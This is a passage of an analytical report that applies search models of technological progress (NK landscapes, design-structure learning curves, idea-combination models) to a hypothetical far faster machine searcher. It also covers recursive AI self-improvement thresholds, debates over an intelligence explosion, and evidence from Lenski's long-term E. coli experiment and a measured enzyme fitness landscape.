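Even a searcher that knows every number in an NK landscape may be unable to find the best design. Finding it is NP-hard if K is at least 2 and components can interact with any others. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The problem is difficult because interactions can express logical conditions. With K = 2, each contribution depends on three components, and it can equal 1 if their versions satisfy some condition and 0 otherwise. A design with a perfect score must then satisfy all the conditions at once, and deciding whether such a design exists is a standard example of a hard problem.

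If each component interacts only with its neighbours in a ring, the best design is easy to find. The searcher works along the ring and, for each setting of the last K components, keeps only the best choice of everything before them, because those earlier choices don't directly affect the contributions still to be counted. The searcher repeats this for each setting of the first K components, so that the two ends of the ring match. With 1,000 components and K = 2, this takes about 32,000 steps, although there are about 10³⁰¹ designs. The difficulty of the search can therefore depend more on how the interactions are arranged than on how many there are.

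Even a local optimum can be hard to reach. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) showed that finding one is PLS-complete for NK landscapes with K of at least 2, which places it among the hardest local search problems. Some of these landscapes have starting points from which every path of single-component improvements to a local optimum is exponentially long, so choosing among the improvements more cleverly would not help.

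Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, calls landscapes hard if a searcher cannot reach any local optimum in a feasible time. He shows that even a landscape with only one peak can be hard. On hard landscapes, the gains available from nearby changes must shrink as a power law, which is slower than exponentially. A search could therefore keep finding ever smaller improvements for as long as anyone could observe it, even though the number of designs is finite.

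NK landscapes can therefore produce slow, continuing progress as well as a complete stop. Of two industries with no recent large improvements, one could be at a local optimum and the other on a long path upwards.

Knowing how the components interact can help a great deal in some of these cases. Kaznatcheev and colleagues (2020), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, show that a simple chain of components with three versions each can contain an exponentially long sequence of improvements. A local searcher could take an enormous time to follow it. But an engineer who knew how each pair of neighbours interacts could work along the chain as described above, considering about 9,000 pairs of versions for 1,000 components. Engineers can also choose their search algorithm, whereas *The computational complexity of progress*, an online essay, describes evolution as unable to do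 so.

These hardness results all concern worst cases. They prove that hard landscapes exist, usually with carefully arranged contributions, but not that the landscape of an engine or a battery is hard. On a landscape where every component affects every other at random, local search typically stops after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N. How common hard landscapes are in nature is an open empirical question, as Kaznatcheev acknowledges.

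The results also do not rule out finding a good design quickly. On the large ring with K = 1 that Evans and Steinsaltz analysed, a typical local optimum achieves almost four-fifths of the possible gain over a random design. A manufacturer would usually be happy with an excellent engine, even without proof that no better one exists.

### What each ability changes in the models

In the design-structure model, knowledge and redesign can affect how often attempts succeed, the difficulty exponent γ, and the design complexity d*. Only changes to γ or d* alter the long-run rate of improvement per attempt.

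Suppose a simulation lets engineers discard 999 of every 1,000 bad designs without building them, and never discards a good one. While successes are still rare, each design they build is almost 1,000 times as likely to succeed. If this ratio stays the same, the cost curve on logarithmic axes moves down but keeps its slope. With γ = 2 and d* = 3, the cost eventually becomes about a third of what it would have been after the same number of physical trials without the simulation. Each later halving of the cost still requires the total number of attempts to grow 64-fold.

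Theory can lower γ if it gives engineers a value they would otherwise have to find by trial. Suppose a component's cost is proportional to the larger of two errors, one in its thickness and one in its manufacturing temperature. If both errors are random, the chance that the cost is below c is proportional to c², so γ is 2. If theory gives the right temperature, engineers only have to find the thickness, and γ falls to 1.

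Redesign lowers d* if it removes interactions that hold back the slowest component. The cooling controller would do this by separating the flame from the cooling. The table shows how each change affects an engine that starts with γ = 2 and d* = 3.

| Ability | What it changes | γ | d* | Increase in total attempts needed to cut the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | – | 2 | 3 | 1 million times |
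| Discarding a fixed share of bad designs | Success rate per attempt | 2 | 3 | 1 million times |
| Theory that settles one of the two unknowns | γ | 1 | 3 | 1,000 times |
| Redesign that separates the flame from the cooling | d* | 2 | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Theory and redesign together | γ and d* | 1 | 2 | 100 times |

Lower exponents are hard to achieve. A redesign that separates two components may require changes to both of them and to the parts around them, so blind search would seldom get it right. Theory also has to remain accurate as the design improves. A simulation with a 5% error can identify a blade that is 30% better, but it can't reliably identify one that is 1% better.

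The table has no counterpart to escaping a local optimum, because the design-structure model has no local optima. In NK landscapes, a mental map, a change to a whole group of components, or a new component can restart a search that has stopped at a local optimum.

A record of physical attempts could help show which ability lowered costs in a real industry. A better screening method should cause a single drop in costs, which should then fall along the old slope. Reducing γ or d* should make the slope steeper and keep it that way.

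## What the models predict for a far faster searcher

Suppose a machine makes S times as many attempts a year as an industry's engineers do. It searches blindly and works on the same components with the same interactions, so only its speed differs. McNerney and colleagues, Kauffman and Levin, and Basnet and Magee did not study such a searcher, so the figures below apply their formulas to a new case.

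### One curve, two ways to measure it

In the design-structure model, cost falls as m^(−1/(γd)). Here m is the number of attempts so far, γ describes how rare cheap versions of a component are, and d is the number of components that a change affects. If the machine and the engineers both start on a new technology today, the machine will always have made S times as many attempts. At any later date, its product is therefore cheaper by a factor of

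S^(1/(γd))

The table gives this factor for γ = 1.

| Connectivity (d) | Cost advantage at 1,000 times the speed | Cost advantage at 1 million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 3 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 4 times |

When d is 6, searching a million times faster makes the product only ten times cheaper at any given date. But whatever d is, the machine reaches each cost a million times sooner than the engineers, so it takes 26 minutes to reach a cost that takes them 50 years.

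Both statements describe the same curve. On logarithmic axes, cost plotted against time is a straight line sloping down, and the machine's extra speed puts its whole line to the left of the engineers' line by a factor of S. The vertical gap between the two lines depends on their slope, so it is small for a highly connected technology, whose line is nearly flat.

With d = 3, the total number of attempts must grow eightfold each time the cost halves. The machine matches the engineers' 50 years of work in 26 minutes and halves the cost again three and a half hours after the start. The next halvings come 28 hours, 9 days, 75 days, 20 months and 13 years after the start, so someone who judged by the first day alone would badly overestimate the later pace.

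The right measure of a faster searcher's advantage depends on the purpose. If a solar panel only has to become cheaper than coal power, what matters is when that happens, and a searcher ten times as fast gets there in a tenth of the time. For a buyer comparing prices in a given year, the advantage is much smaller.

### Speeding up an old technology

Most technologies already have a history, and past attempts have used up the easiest improvements. Take an industry that has worked at a steady pace for 50 years and then spends one year at 1,000 times that pace. Its total rises from 50 years' worth of attempts to 1,050, which is 21 times as many. The cost is therefore multiplied by

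21^(−1/(γd))

For γ = 1, the machine cuts the cost to about 5% of its previous level if d is 1, 36% if d is 3, and 74% if d is 10. Without the machine, another year of work at d = 3 would have cut the cost by 0.7%.

If the machine searches at a constant pace, the initial burst of improvement soon fades. With d = 3, the cost falls by 64% in the first year, 20% in the second, 12% in the third and 3% in the tenth.

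An industry that has been expanding has more to gain from faster search. If its attempts have grown by 12.5% a year for a long time, all its past attempts equal only about eight years of work at the current pace. A year at 1,000 times that pace would then multiply the total number of attempts by about 120, and with d = 3 the cost would fall to a fifth of its current level.

If attempts continue to grow by 12.5% a year from this higher level, performance eventually goes back to improving by 4% a year, but it stays ten times as high as it would have been without the machine. A single increase in speed therefore raises performance permanently but raises its growth rate only temporarily. Performance would keep growing faster than 4% a year only if attempts kept growing by more than 12.5% a year.

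### Local optima, long jumps and larger changes

On an NK landscape, a faster local searcher reaches the same local optimum sooner if it starts from the same design and tries the same changes in the same order. With a thousand fully interacting components, local search ends after about two thousand attempts. Engineers who made one attempt a day would need about five and a half years, and a machine a million times faster would need about three minutes.

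Long jumps let the search continue, but success soon becomes rare. Under the record rule, making a million times as many jumps adds only about 14 expected improvements (ln 1,000,000), and these are fairly small. With 100 fully interacting components, the best of a million random designs performs at about 0.64, and the best of a million million at about 0.70. Local search reaches 0.57 after a couple of hundred attempts, and the best design on the landscape performs at about 0.82.

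A fast searcher can also use its speed to try larger changes. A design with a thousand components has 1,000 possible single changes, about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. In the time engineers need to check the single changes, a machine a million times faster can also check every pair and triple. In the simplified three-component engine, trying triples would be enough to get from the all-old local optimum to the best design.

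The benefit of checking pairs and triples of components depends on how the components interact. If all of a design's thousand components affect one another, checking every pair and triple raises the typical result only from 0.53 to 0.55. Testing every possible design of a large technology is still impractical, because a million-fold increase in speed allows an exhaustive search of only 20 more components with two versions each.

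### Running out of ideas to combine

In Basnet and Magee's model of combining ideas, a technology improves at a rate of A × g/d. A describes how the technology's performance scales, and g is the growth rate of a pool of ideas that all technologies share. If a machine completes S time steps while human inventors complete one, g becomes S times as high, and so does every technology's rate of improvement.

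Better judgement about which ideas fit together would do much less. In the model, g is ln(1 + P/2), where P is the share of combinations that succeed, so raising P from 0.25 to its maximum of 1 multiplies g by only 3.4.

The fast growth lasts until the combinations run out. At g = 0.118, a pool that starts with ten basic ideas reaches its limit after about 39 steps. If human inventors take a year for each step, a machine 1,000 times faster reaches the limit in about two weeks.

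After two weeks, the pool is 102 times as large as at the start. A furnace-like technology with A = 1 and d = 3 is then 4.7 times as good, while a chip-like one with A = 3 and d = 1 is about a million times as good. The same period could therefore transform one industry and improve another moderately.

After that, further progress depends on new basic ideas from science. Whenever a new idea doubles the limit, the machine uses up the new combinations in about two days. If scientists supplied a basic idea every six years, the pool would grow by an average of 12% a year, almost exactly the rate human inventors achieved without the machine. The growth would come in two-day bursts about six years apart.

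A machine might also speed up science. But in the version of Basnet and Magee's model where science and technology eventually hold each other back permanently, a faster searcher would only reach that point sooner.

### Tests that take time

An engineer can calculate faster with a better computer, but a test of whether a turbine blade lasts 1,000 hours may still take 1,000 hours. Suppose that such testing takes up a tenth of the time for each attempt and nobody can shorten it. If the rest becomes S times faster, the whole attempt becomes faster by a factor of

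1 / (0.1 + 0.9/S)

The overall speedup is 5.3 for S = 10 and just under 10 for S = 1 million. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. At d = 3 and S = 1 million, the limit reduces the machine's cost advantage at a given date from a factor of 100 to about 2.2.

The limit applies to attempts made one after another. A company with a thousand test stands can make more attempts a year, although each attempt still takes just as long and the stands cost money.

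Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks for signs that a field is limited by access to its equipment. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so thinking twice as fast would do little to speed up their work. But many laboratories close at night, which suggests that the researchers' time is scarcer than the equipment's. This is good evidence that somewhat faster researchers would be useful. We can infer little from it about a million-fold speedup, because a laboratory that now works eight hours a day could only triple its testing by running around the clock.

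Yudkowsky also argues that if equipment became the main obstacle, a sensible investor would put money into faster equipment. He concedes that building equipment takes much longer than rewriting software, so the wait for it could still delay a fast machine for some time.

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl included the cost of testing in a model of guided search (*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, 2023). An innovator looks for a successful combination, such as a drug molecule, among 2^N possibilities. A predictive model, which may rely on theory, intuition or AI, gives each candidate a probability of success. The innovator tests the most promising candidate first and works down the list, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's probability of success is too low to justify the cost of a test.

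Suppose a firm needs one success, worth $100, and has three candidates with success chances of 40%, 30% and 20%. Each test costs $10. If the firm tests them one after another and stops at the first success, it has a 66% chance of success and an expected profit of $46. If it has to start all its tests at the same time, it pays for the later ones even when the first would have been enough. The third test is then not worth its $10, because it helps only in the 42% of cases where the other two fail, and so adds an expected $8.40. The firm tests two candidates, with a 58% chance of success and an expected profit of $38.

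But testing in sequence takes longer, and in this example it becomes the worse choice if each test's delay lowers the value of the result by more than about 44%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that there are two natural ways to organise research, with slow tests in parallel or with fast tests in sequence. The fast system may be better for society, but moving to it requires investment and reorganisation, so research could get stuck with the slow one. They discuss "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system chooses an experiment, a robot carries it out and the AI system learns from the result.

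In their model, more accurate predictions can raise the chance of success and shorten the search by moving good candidates up the list. But they warn that these gains may not appear without a large investment in testing capacity. The model shows how testing could become a bottleneck, but it isn't evidence of how severe that bottleneck is in real laboratories.

A blind searcher would benefit even less from faster thinking. If a laboratory can test 100 molecules a year, a machine that proposes 100 million is no more useful than one that proposes 100, unless it can predict which are better.

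### One fast searcher or many copies

A machine could make a million times as many attempts by running a million times faster or by running as a million copies at once. If every attempt is an independent random draw, the best draw is equally good whether the machine makes them in turn or together.

Local search is different because each step starts from the design that the last step produced. On a landscape with a thousand fully interacting components, a thousand copies of the searcher could test every neighbour at once and reach a local optimum in a few rounds. But Kaznatcheev showed that on some landscapes every path to a local optimum is exponentially long. If the shortest path had a billion steps, copies could find each step quickly but would still have to take them all in order, and only a faster searcher could shorten each step further.

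Yudkowsky argues that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because later inventions depend on earlier ones. He thinks human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, who voted on each move. The team played far better than its individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky suggests copies of an AI system might cooperate better, since they could pass on skills and whole trains of thought directly. In a footnote, he adds that Kasparov was reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence.

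Close cooperation has a disadvantage on a rugged landscape, where it helps if searchers end up in different places. If ten local searchers start from random versions of the three-component engine, each with a 69% chance of reaching the best design, the chance that at least one reaches it is 99.999%. But ten copies of one searcher that start from the all-old engine and change one component at a time will all stay there.

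In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms on landscapes with 48 yes-or-no decisions. The firms changed one decision at a time and learned from others only when no single change helped. In one version, a stuck firm copied the best firm it could observe. In another, it checked a shared catalogue of partial designs common among the leading firms and chose the one that would work best with its own design.

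Copying the best firm reduced the diversity of designs by 0.140 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.060 for the catalogue. Diversity also had a large effect on the best design that any firm found. Lowering it to the smallest value tested did about thirteen times as much harm as filling the catalogue from random firms instead of top performers.

These simulations do not show that sharing by itself reduces diversity, because the two versions also differ in where the ideas come from, how much a firm copies and whether it checks the fit first. Almirall and Tucci mention generative AI only as an illustration. But the results suggest that many copies of a fast searcher on a rugged landscape should start from different designs, and that each should test a shared idea on its own design before adopting it.

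### A searcher that improves its own speed

So far, the machine's speed has stayed constant. If the technology it improves is its own hardware or software, it may become faster as it succeeds. Suppose that its speed is proportional to the technology's performance, which is the inverse of cost. In the design-structure model, performance grows as m^α, where α is 1/(γd*) and d* is the design complexity. The number of attempts then follows

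dm/dt ∝ m^α

If α is below 1, performance grows as t^(α/(1−α)), a power of time. If α is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. If α is above 1, it becomes infinite after a finite time.

The table applies this to a technology on which people have already made as many attempts as the machine would in ten years at its initial speed. Performance starts at 1.

| α | One combination that gives this α | Performance after 50 years at constant speed | Performance after 50 years if speed rises with performance |
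|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | γ = 1, d* = 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1/2 | γ = 1, d* = 2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | γ = 1, d* = 1 | 6 | 148 |
| 3/2 | γ = 1/3, d* = 2 | 14.7 | infinite after 20 years |

A technology with the typical progress ratio of 80% has an α of about 0.32, so its future would resemble the first row. The searcher would keep getting faster, but the difficulty of finding improvements would grow faster than its speed. For computer chips, favourable scaling could make γ as low as 1/3, and α would then exceed 1 unless d* were at least 3.

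The infinite value is not a realistic forecast, because the equation includes no physical limit and no minimum time for an attempt. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth becomes infinite in finite time only if the lengths of successive improvement cycles add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If every cycle includes a test that takes at least a week, infinitely many cycles would take forever, so performance stays finite at every date. Performance could still grow faster than exponentially if the gains per cycle kept increasing.

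The result also depends on how strongly performance affects speed. If doubling performance multiplies speed by 2^b, the threshold is αb = 1 instead of α = 1. With an α of 1/3, b would have to exceed 3, so a machine twice as good would have to search more than eight times as fast. Acceleration is therefore possible even with diminishing returns to each attempt, but it requires stronger feedback from performance to speed.

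*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of feedback in AI research. It measures algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power developers need to train an AI system to a given level of ability. Its central quantity, the total elasticity, is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with outside inputs such as researchers and computing power held fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. At 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 the percentage growth rate keeps rising without further outside inputs.

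Applied to the design-structure model, their measure is 1 − 1/α + b, which exceeds 1 exactly when αb exceeds 1. Their "return to research" corresponds to α. They estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. That estimate is far above the 0.32 of a typical manufactured product, but it is the ratio of two rough estimates and gives no information about how the parts of an AI system interact.

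Cunningham and colleagues then use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a separate survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points, which gives about 9% a point. The true figure is probably lower, because the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Their numbers imply an αb of about 0.56, a little over half the threshold.

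They add that the benefit per point has probably been rising, so a result below the threshold today does not rule out acceleration soon. Two of the paper's co-authors, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, call the calibration "very loose" in a note and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

The feedback could also weaken as AI systems improve, because they may speed up some parts of AI research more than others. If two processes each account for half of the computing cost, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to cause growth spurts that end when the slower part limits further progress. The design-structure model predicts the same pattern when a component with few interactions improves quickly, leaving most of the cost in a highly connected one.

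A machine that starts out faster would go through all of this sooner, but its initial speed affects neither α nor b. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with the simplest version of a different model, in which higher research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether progress amplifies itself. Rapid improvement alone therefore doesn't show that a feedback loop has passed the threshold.

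### Does greater intelligence mean more attempts?

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers have disagreed about whether diminishing returns would prevent it.

Yudkowsky takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, but he also describes the opposite case, which he calls the intelligence fizzle. Most search spaces are exponentially large, and searchers soon find the easy improvements. An AI system that invests work w in improving itself may therefore gain only log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), which is so little more that for w = 1 million, both round to 13.8.

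Blind search produces these returns when performance has an exponential tail. If very good designs are more common, as in a Pareto tail, the gain is a power of w and reinvesting it adds more. The fizzle argument therefore depends on the distribution of designs as well as the size of the search space.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives another example of improvement levelling off. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence never exceeds double its starting level. This limit depends on how fast the gains shrink. If the nth gain were proportional to 1/n instead, intelligence would grow without limit. The paper also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that problems get harder as research advances.

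In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses diminishing returns to argue that the growth assumptions behind predictions of an intelligence explosion lack sufficient support. According to a summary of the paper, exponential increases in computing power have historically brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, and the prediction of weather and oil reserves.

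This pattern is evidence that more computing alone brings diminishing returns, but the strength of that evidence depends on the units. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, so each 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a system's rating rises linearly as computing grows exponentially, its odds of winning follow a power law in computing, and the exponent determines how quickly returns diminish. Neither scale directly measures how much better the system would be at designing AI.

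*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained faster-than-exponential growth a strong assumption, citing Thorstad. It adds that obstacles in finite systems usually slow growth long before it could become infinite, which produces an S-curve.

An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers supports the opposite conclusion. As the same *Summary* describes it, small differences in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can lead to very large differences in what people design. Turing did not get his results by making the same attempts as an average person, only faster.

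The two sides therefore differ partly on what greater intelligence does to a search. If it produces more attempts of the same kind, S rises while γ and d* stay the same, and highly connected technologies gain little at any given date. If it changes how the search is done, γ or d* may fall. In the earlier engine example, theory and redesign together lowered γd* from 6 to 2. For a tenfold cut in cost, that has the same effect as a 10,000-fold increase in speed.

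Yudkowsky bases his case for large returns mainly on human evolution. Brains grew only about fourfold in five million years, and later gains in ability do not seem to have required exponentially more natural selection than earlier ones. People have also never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI system could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with.

Yudkowsky acknowledges a serious objection. Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate across a large population. Crossing the threshold to language may have been a one-time gain that an AI system could not repeat. He replies that it seems unlikely that all the important thresholds are in the past.

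Human research does not settle the matter either. Yudkowsky observes that adding scientists speeds up science surprisingly little, but this has two possible explanations, and only one would also apply to AI. He mostly blames institutions and slow communication, which AI systems might avoid. The design-structure model, however, predicts small gains even with perfect cooperation. With γd* = 3, ten times as many attempts a year make a product only 2.2 times as good at any given date.

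A better search method also has to be found. If an AI system finds it by trial and error, improvements to its search methods could become rarer too, because the parts of its own software may interact. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI research agents will become good at optimising measurable results before they become good at making major breakthroughs. In the search models, such agents would raise S well before they lowered γ or d*.

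## Measured returns to more search

Companies rarely record their failed attempts, so researchers cannot measure directly from an industry's history how gains change as attempts accumulate. Biologists and programmers have run searches that are easier to measure. They keep the conditions fixed, score every result on the same scale, and either continue for many years or test very many variants.

### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

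In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold on a small supply of glucose. That is about 6.6 generations a day, so 60,000 generations take about 25 years. Mutations are blind search attempts that each start from the current design, and natural selection keeps those that help the bacteria outgrow their competitors.

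The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, which lets them grow descendants and their ancestor together and compare their growth rates. Fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's. At a fitness of 1.7, the descendants double 17 times while the ancestor doubles 10 times.

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes large, step-like gains in the first 2,000 generations or so, followed by much slower improvement. In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations:

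levelling curve: fitness = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

power law: fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The levelling curve never exceeds a fitness of 1.70, whereas the power law has no upper limit, although in the long run fitness rises by only 6.8% each time the number of generations doubles.

| Generations | Levelling curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
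| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two curves are close together throughout the period the data cover, so comparing their forecasts is a better test than comparing their fit. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the curve that levels off underestimated the later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately.

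Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested the forecasts on new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Average fitness rose by 5.1% over those 20,000 generations. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the levelling curve 1.3%. Even the power law slightly underestimated the gain (p = 0.035).

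Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the original 50,000 generations. The power law still fitted slightly better than the levelling curve, accounting for 70.1% of the variation compared with 68.2%. They applied the power law to the gain in fitness over the ancestor instead of to fitness itself, and got an exponent of 0.30 instead of 0.095. Their version gives a fitness of about 2.8 after a million generations, compared with 2.25 in the original. The experiment is therefore good evidence that improvement continued, though it only weakly supports any particular exponent.

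Lenski and colleagues conclude that adaptation can continue indefinitely, "or at least for a long time", in a constant environment. The qualification is sensible, since no bacterium can grow infinitely fast. But they note that even millions of generations from now, the power law predicts growth rates that some bacterial species already reach. A physical limit could therefore exist without visibly affecting the curve.

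The shape of the curve is not enough to determine why the gains shrink. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived a power law from a model in which a useful mutation helps less when the bacterium is already fitter. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that a slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between explanations, including some in which mutations do not interact directly. Industrial learning curves have the same limitation.

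Wiser (2015) found the same kind of power law in Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with random errors. The power law appeared in both the simplest and the most complex environments he tried. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on a detail of bacterial biology.

### Populations that got stuck, and one that found a new food

The populations behind the average curve differ widely. One, Ara+1, had the lowest fitness at all three test points and gained the least, 2.5% compared with 3.7% to 7.6% for the others. If gains depended only on current fitness, the least fit population should have improved fastest. Lenski and colleagues infer that Ara+1 is stuck in a part of the landscape with fewer or smaller improvements. It is the experiment's closest example of a population at a local optimum, although it was still improving slowly.

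Another population, Ara+4, gained only 0.9% between generations 40,000 and 50,000 and then 5.2% in the next 10,000. Its mutation rate had not increased. An observer at generation 50,000 could easily have thought the population was near its limit.

A third population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid from the start but that no other population could use. The researchers left this population out of the fitness comparisons because their standard test no longer worked for it. The measured curve therefore shows how populations improved at an existing way of living, and omits the most radical innovation in the experiment.

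### A hundredfold higher mutation rate

Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, so they provide a rough test of faster search. They were fitter than each of the other six at every test point, but the reported spread across all nine populations implies an average advantage of no more than about 10%. If 100 times as many mutations had the same effect as 100 times as many generations, the power law would make these populations about 55% fitter.

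Several things could explain the small advantage. The three populations started with normal mutation rates, so they searched faster for only part of the experiment. A higher rate also brings more harmful mutations. These bacteria reproduce without exchanging genes, so if two of them acquire different useful mutations at about the same time, their descendants compete, and one of the mutations usually disappears. Each successful mutation takes many generations to spread through the population, however quickly new mutations arise.

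Engineers can avoid some of these losses because they can discard a harmful change and combine two good ones, so the result is a poor guide to how much they would gain from faster search. But it does show that a search that makes 100 times as many attempts can gain far less than its own improvement curve implies if other steps in the process are no faster.

### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

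Another way to study search is to measure the whole landscape first. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) did this on a small scale in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They changed nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Some changes at these positions make the bacteria resistant. Four possible letters at each position give 4⁹, or 262,144, variants, and each has 27 neighbours that differ from it by one letter.

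The researchers grew bacteria with all these variants together in the presence of the antibiotic for 14 hours. They then used DNA sequencing to see which variants had become more common, and obtained a fitness value for 99.7% of them. About 93% of the variants had an enzyme that did not work. The working variants and their neighbours included 514 peaks. Only 74 of these were high, and those gave the bacteria at least 100 times their original resistance.

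Papkou and colleagues simulated a million local searches from random variants, accepting almost no changes except improvements. Although the landscape has many poor peaks, 76.5% of the searches reached one of its 74 high peaks. Those searches took 5.6 steps on average.

High peaks were easy to reach because many more routes led to them than to low peaks. A typical high peak could be reached through improvements alone from 69% of all variants, and a typical low one from only 28 variants. All 74 high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme. Most successful searches found one of these amino acids first, and from there almost any sequence of improvements led to a good result. The three-component engine behaves similarly if the firm adopts the new flame and keeps it.

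The results also show that extra searches help more when each starts from a new random variant. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 searches from each of 1,000 random starting variants. From 209 of these variants, no search reached a high peak. Repeating the search from the same variant, even 1,000 times, would therefore raise the average chance of success only from 76.5% to about 79%. With a new random starting variant each time, two searches would raise it to 94%, and four to 99.7%.

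Local search also needed few tests. A searcher who tested all 27 neighbours at each step would typically reach a high peak in fewer than 200 tests. Testing every variant would take about 1,500 times as many. That would guarantee finding the best variant, but in most cases it would only improve on a result that was already good.

### What the enzyme does to the NK picture

Papkou and colleagues argue that their result contradicts the predictions of classical models such as NK landscapes, and that other fields may need to reconsider how hard their optimisation problems are. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, dispute how general the result is. For six measured landscapes of genes and proteins, they calculated the chance that local search ends at one of the highest 14% of peaks, the same share as in the enzyme study. The chance ranged from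 32.4% to 96.9%.

Li and Zhang then repeated the calculation on NK landscapes with nine components and four versions of each. The chance of reaching one of the top 14% of peaks fell from 100% with K = 0 to 24.8% with K = 8, the maximum. The NK model therefore allows easy climbs when K is low. Even on the most rugged landscapes, search reached these peaks more than 14% of the time. In every landscape they examined, higher peaks tended to be reachable from more starting points.

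The two groups also disagree about how rugged the enzyme's landscape is. Papkou and colleagues write that a completely random landscape would have about as many peaks as the real one. Li and Zhang randomly shuffled the fitness values of the working variants and found an average of 1,487 peaks, almost three times the real number. When they shuffled the values of all variants, including the nonworking ones, the average was 5,913. By either count, neighbouring variants are much more similar in fitness than they would be in a random landscape.

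Other measurements suggest that low K is common in molecules. *How far can you go?* reports that an exhaustive test of short strands of genetic material that bind to a protein was consistent with K below 1, and that another group estimated K at between 1 and 3 for protein folding. These estimates are far below the values at which local search produces almost average designs.

The enzyme result therefore weakens a common inference from the NK model, that many local optima mean poor results. It does not show that the model is wrong about highly connected designs. The example is also very small, covering nine DNA letters that encode three neighbouring amino acids in one enzyme. The genetic code tends to give similar amino acids similar DNA sequences, which makes it easier to move between good variants, and the design of an aircraft engine need not have a similar property. Li and Zhang's measure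 is also limited because it ranks a peak only against other peaks. A search could reach the top 14% of peaks and still end far below the best one.

### Larger groups of simulated inventors

*Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (Suyama and Sato, 2020) simulates how inventors build new technologies out of old ones. It adapts a program that Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak published in 2006. The simulated inventors start with one logic circuit, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. They wire existing circuits together at random and see what the result does.

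A circuit counts as an invention if it performs one of 16 target functions for the first time, or comes close enough. The easiest target reverses a single input, and the hardest adds two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit counts as an improvement if it does the same job as an existing one with fewer NAND gates. Every inventor can use successful circuits from the next round on. Suyama and Sato ran groups of one, two, four and eight inventors 20 times each, for up to 100,000 rounds.

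No single inventor achieved all 16 targets, and only two of the groups of two did. Of the groups of four, 11 of 19 succeeded (one run crashed), as did all 20 groups of eight. The median time was about 94,000 rounds for groups of four, counting unfinished runs as slower than finished ones, and 51,000 for groups of eight. Doubling the group from four to eight made the search about 1.8 times as fast. After 400,000 total attempts per group, 11 of the 19 groups of four and 10 of the 20 groups of eight had finished, so the total number of attempts mattered much more than the number of inventors making them.

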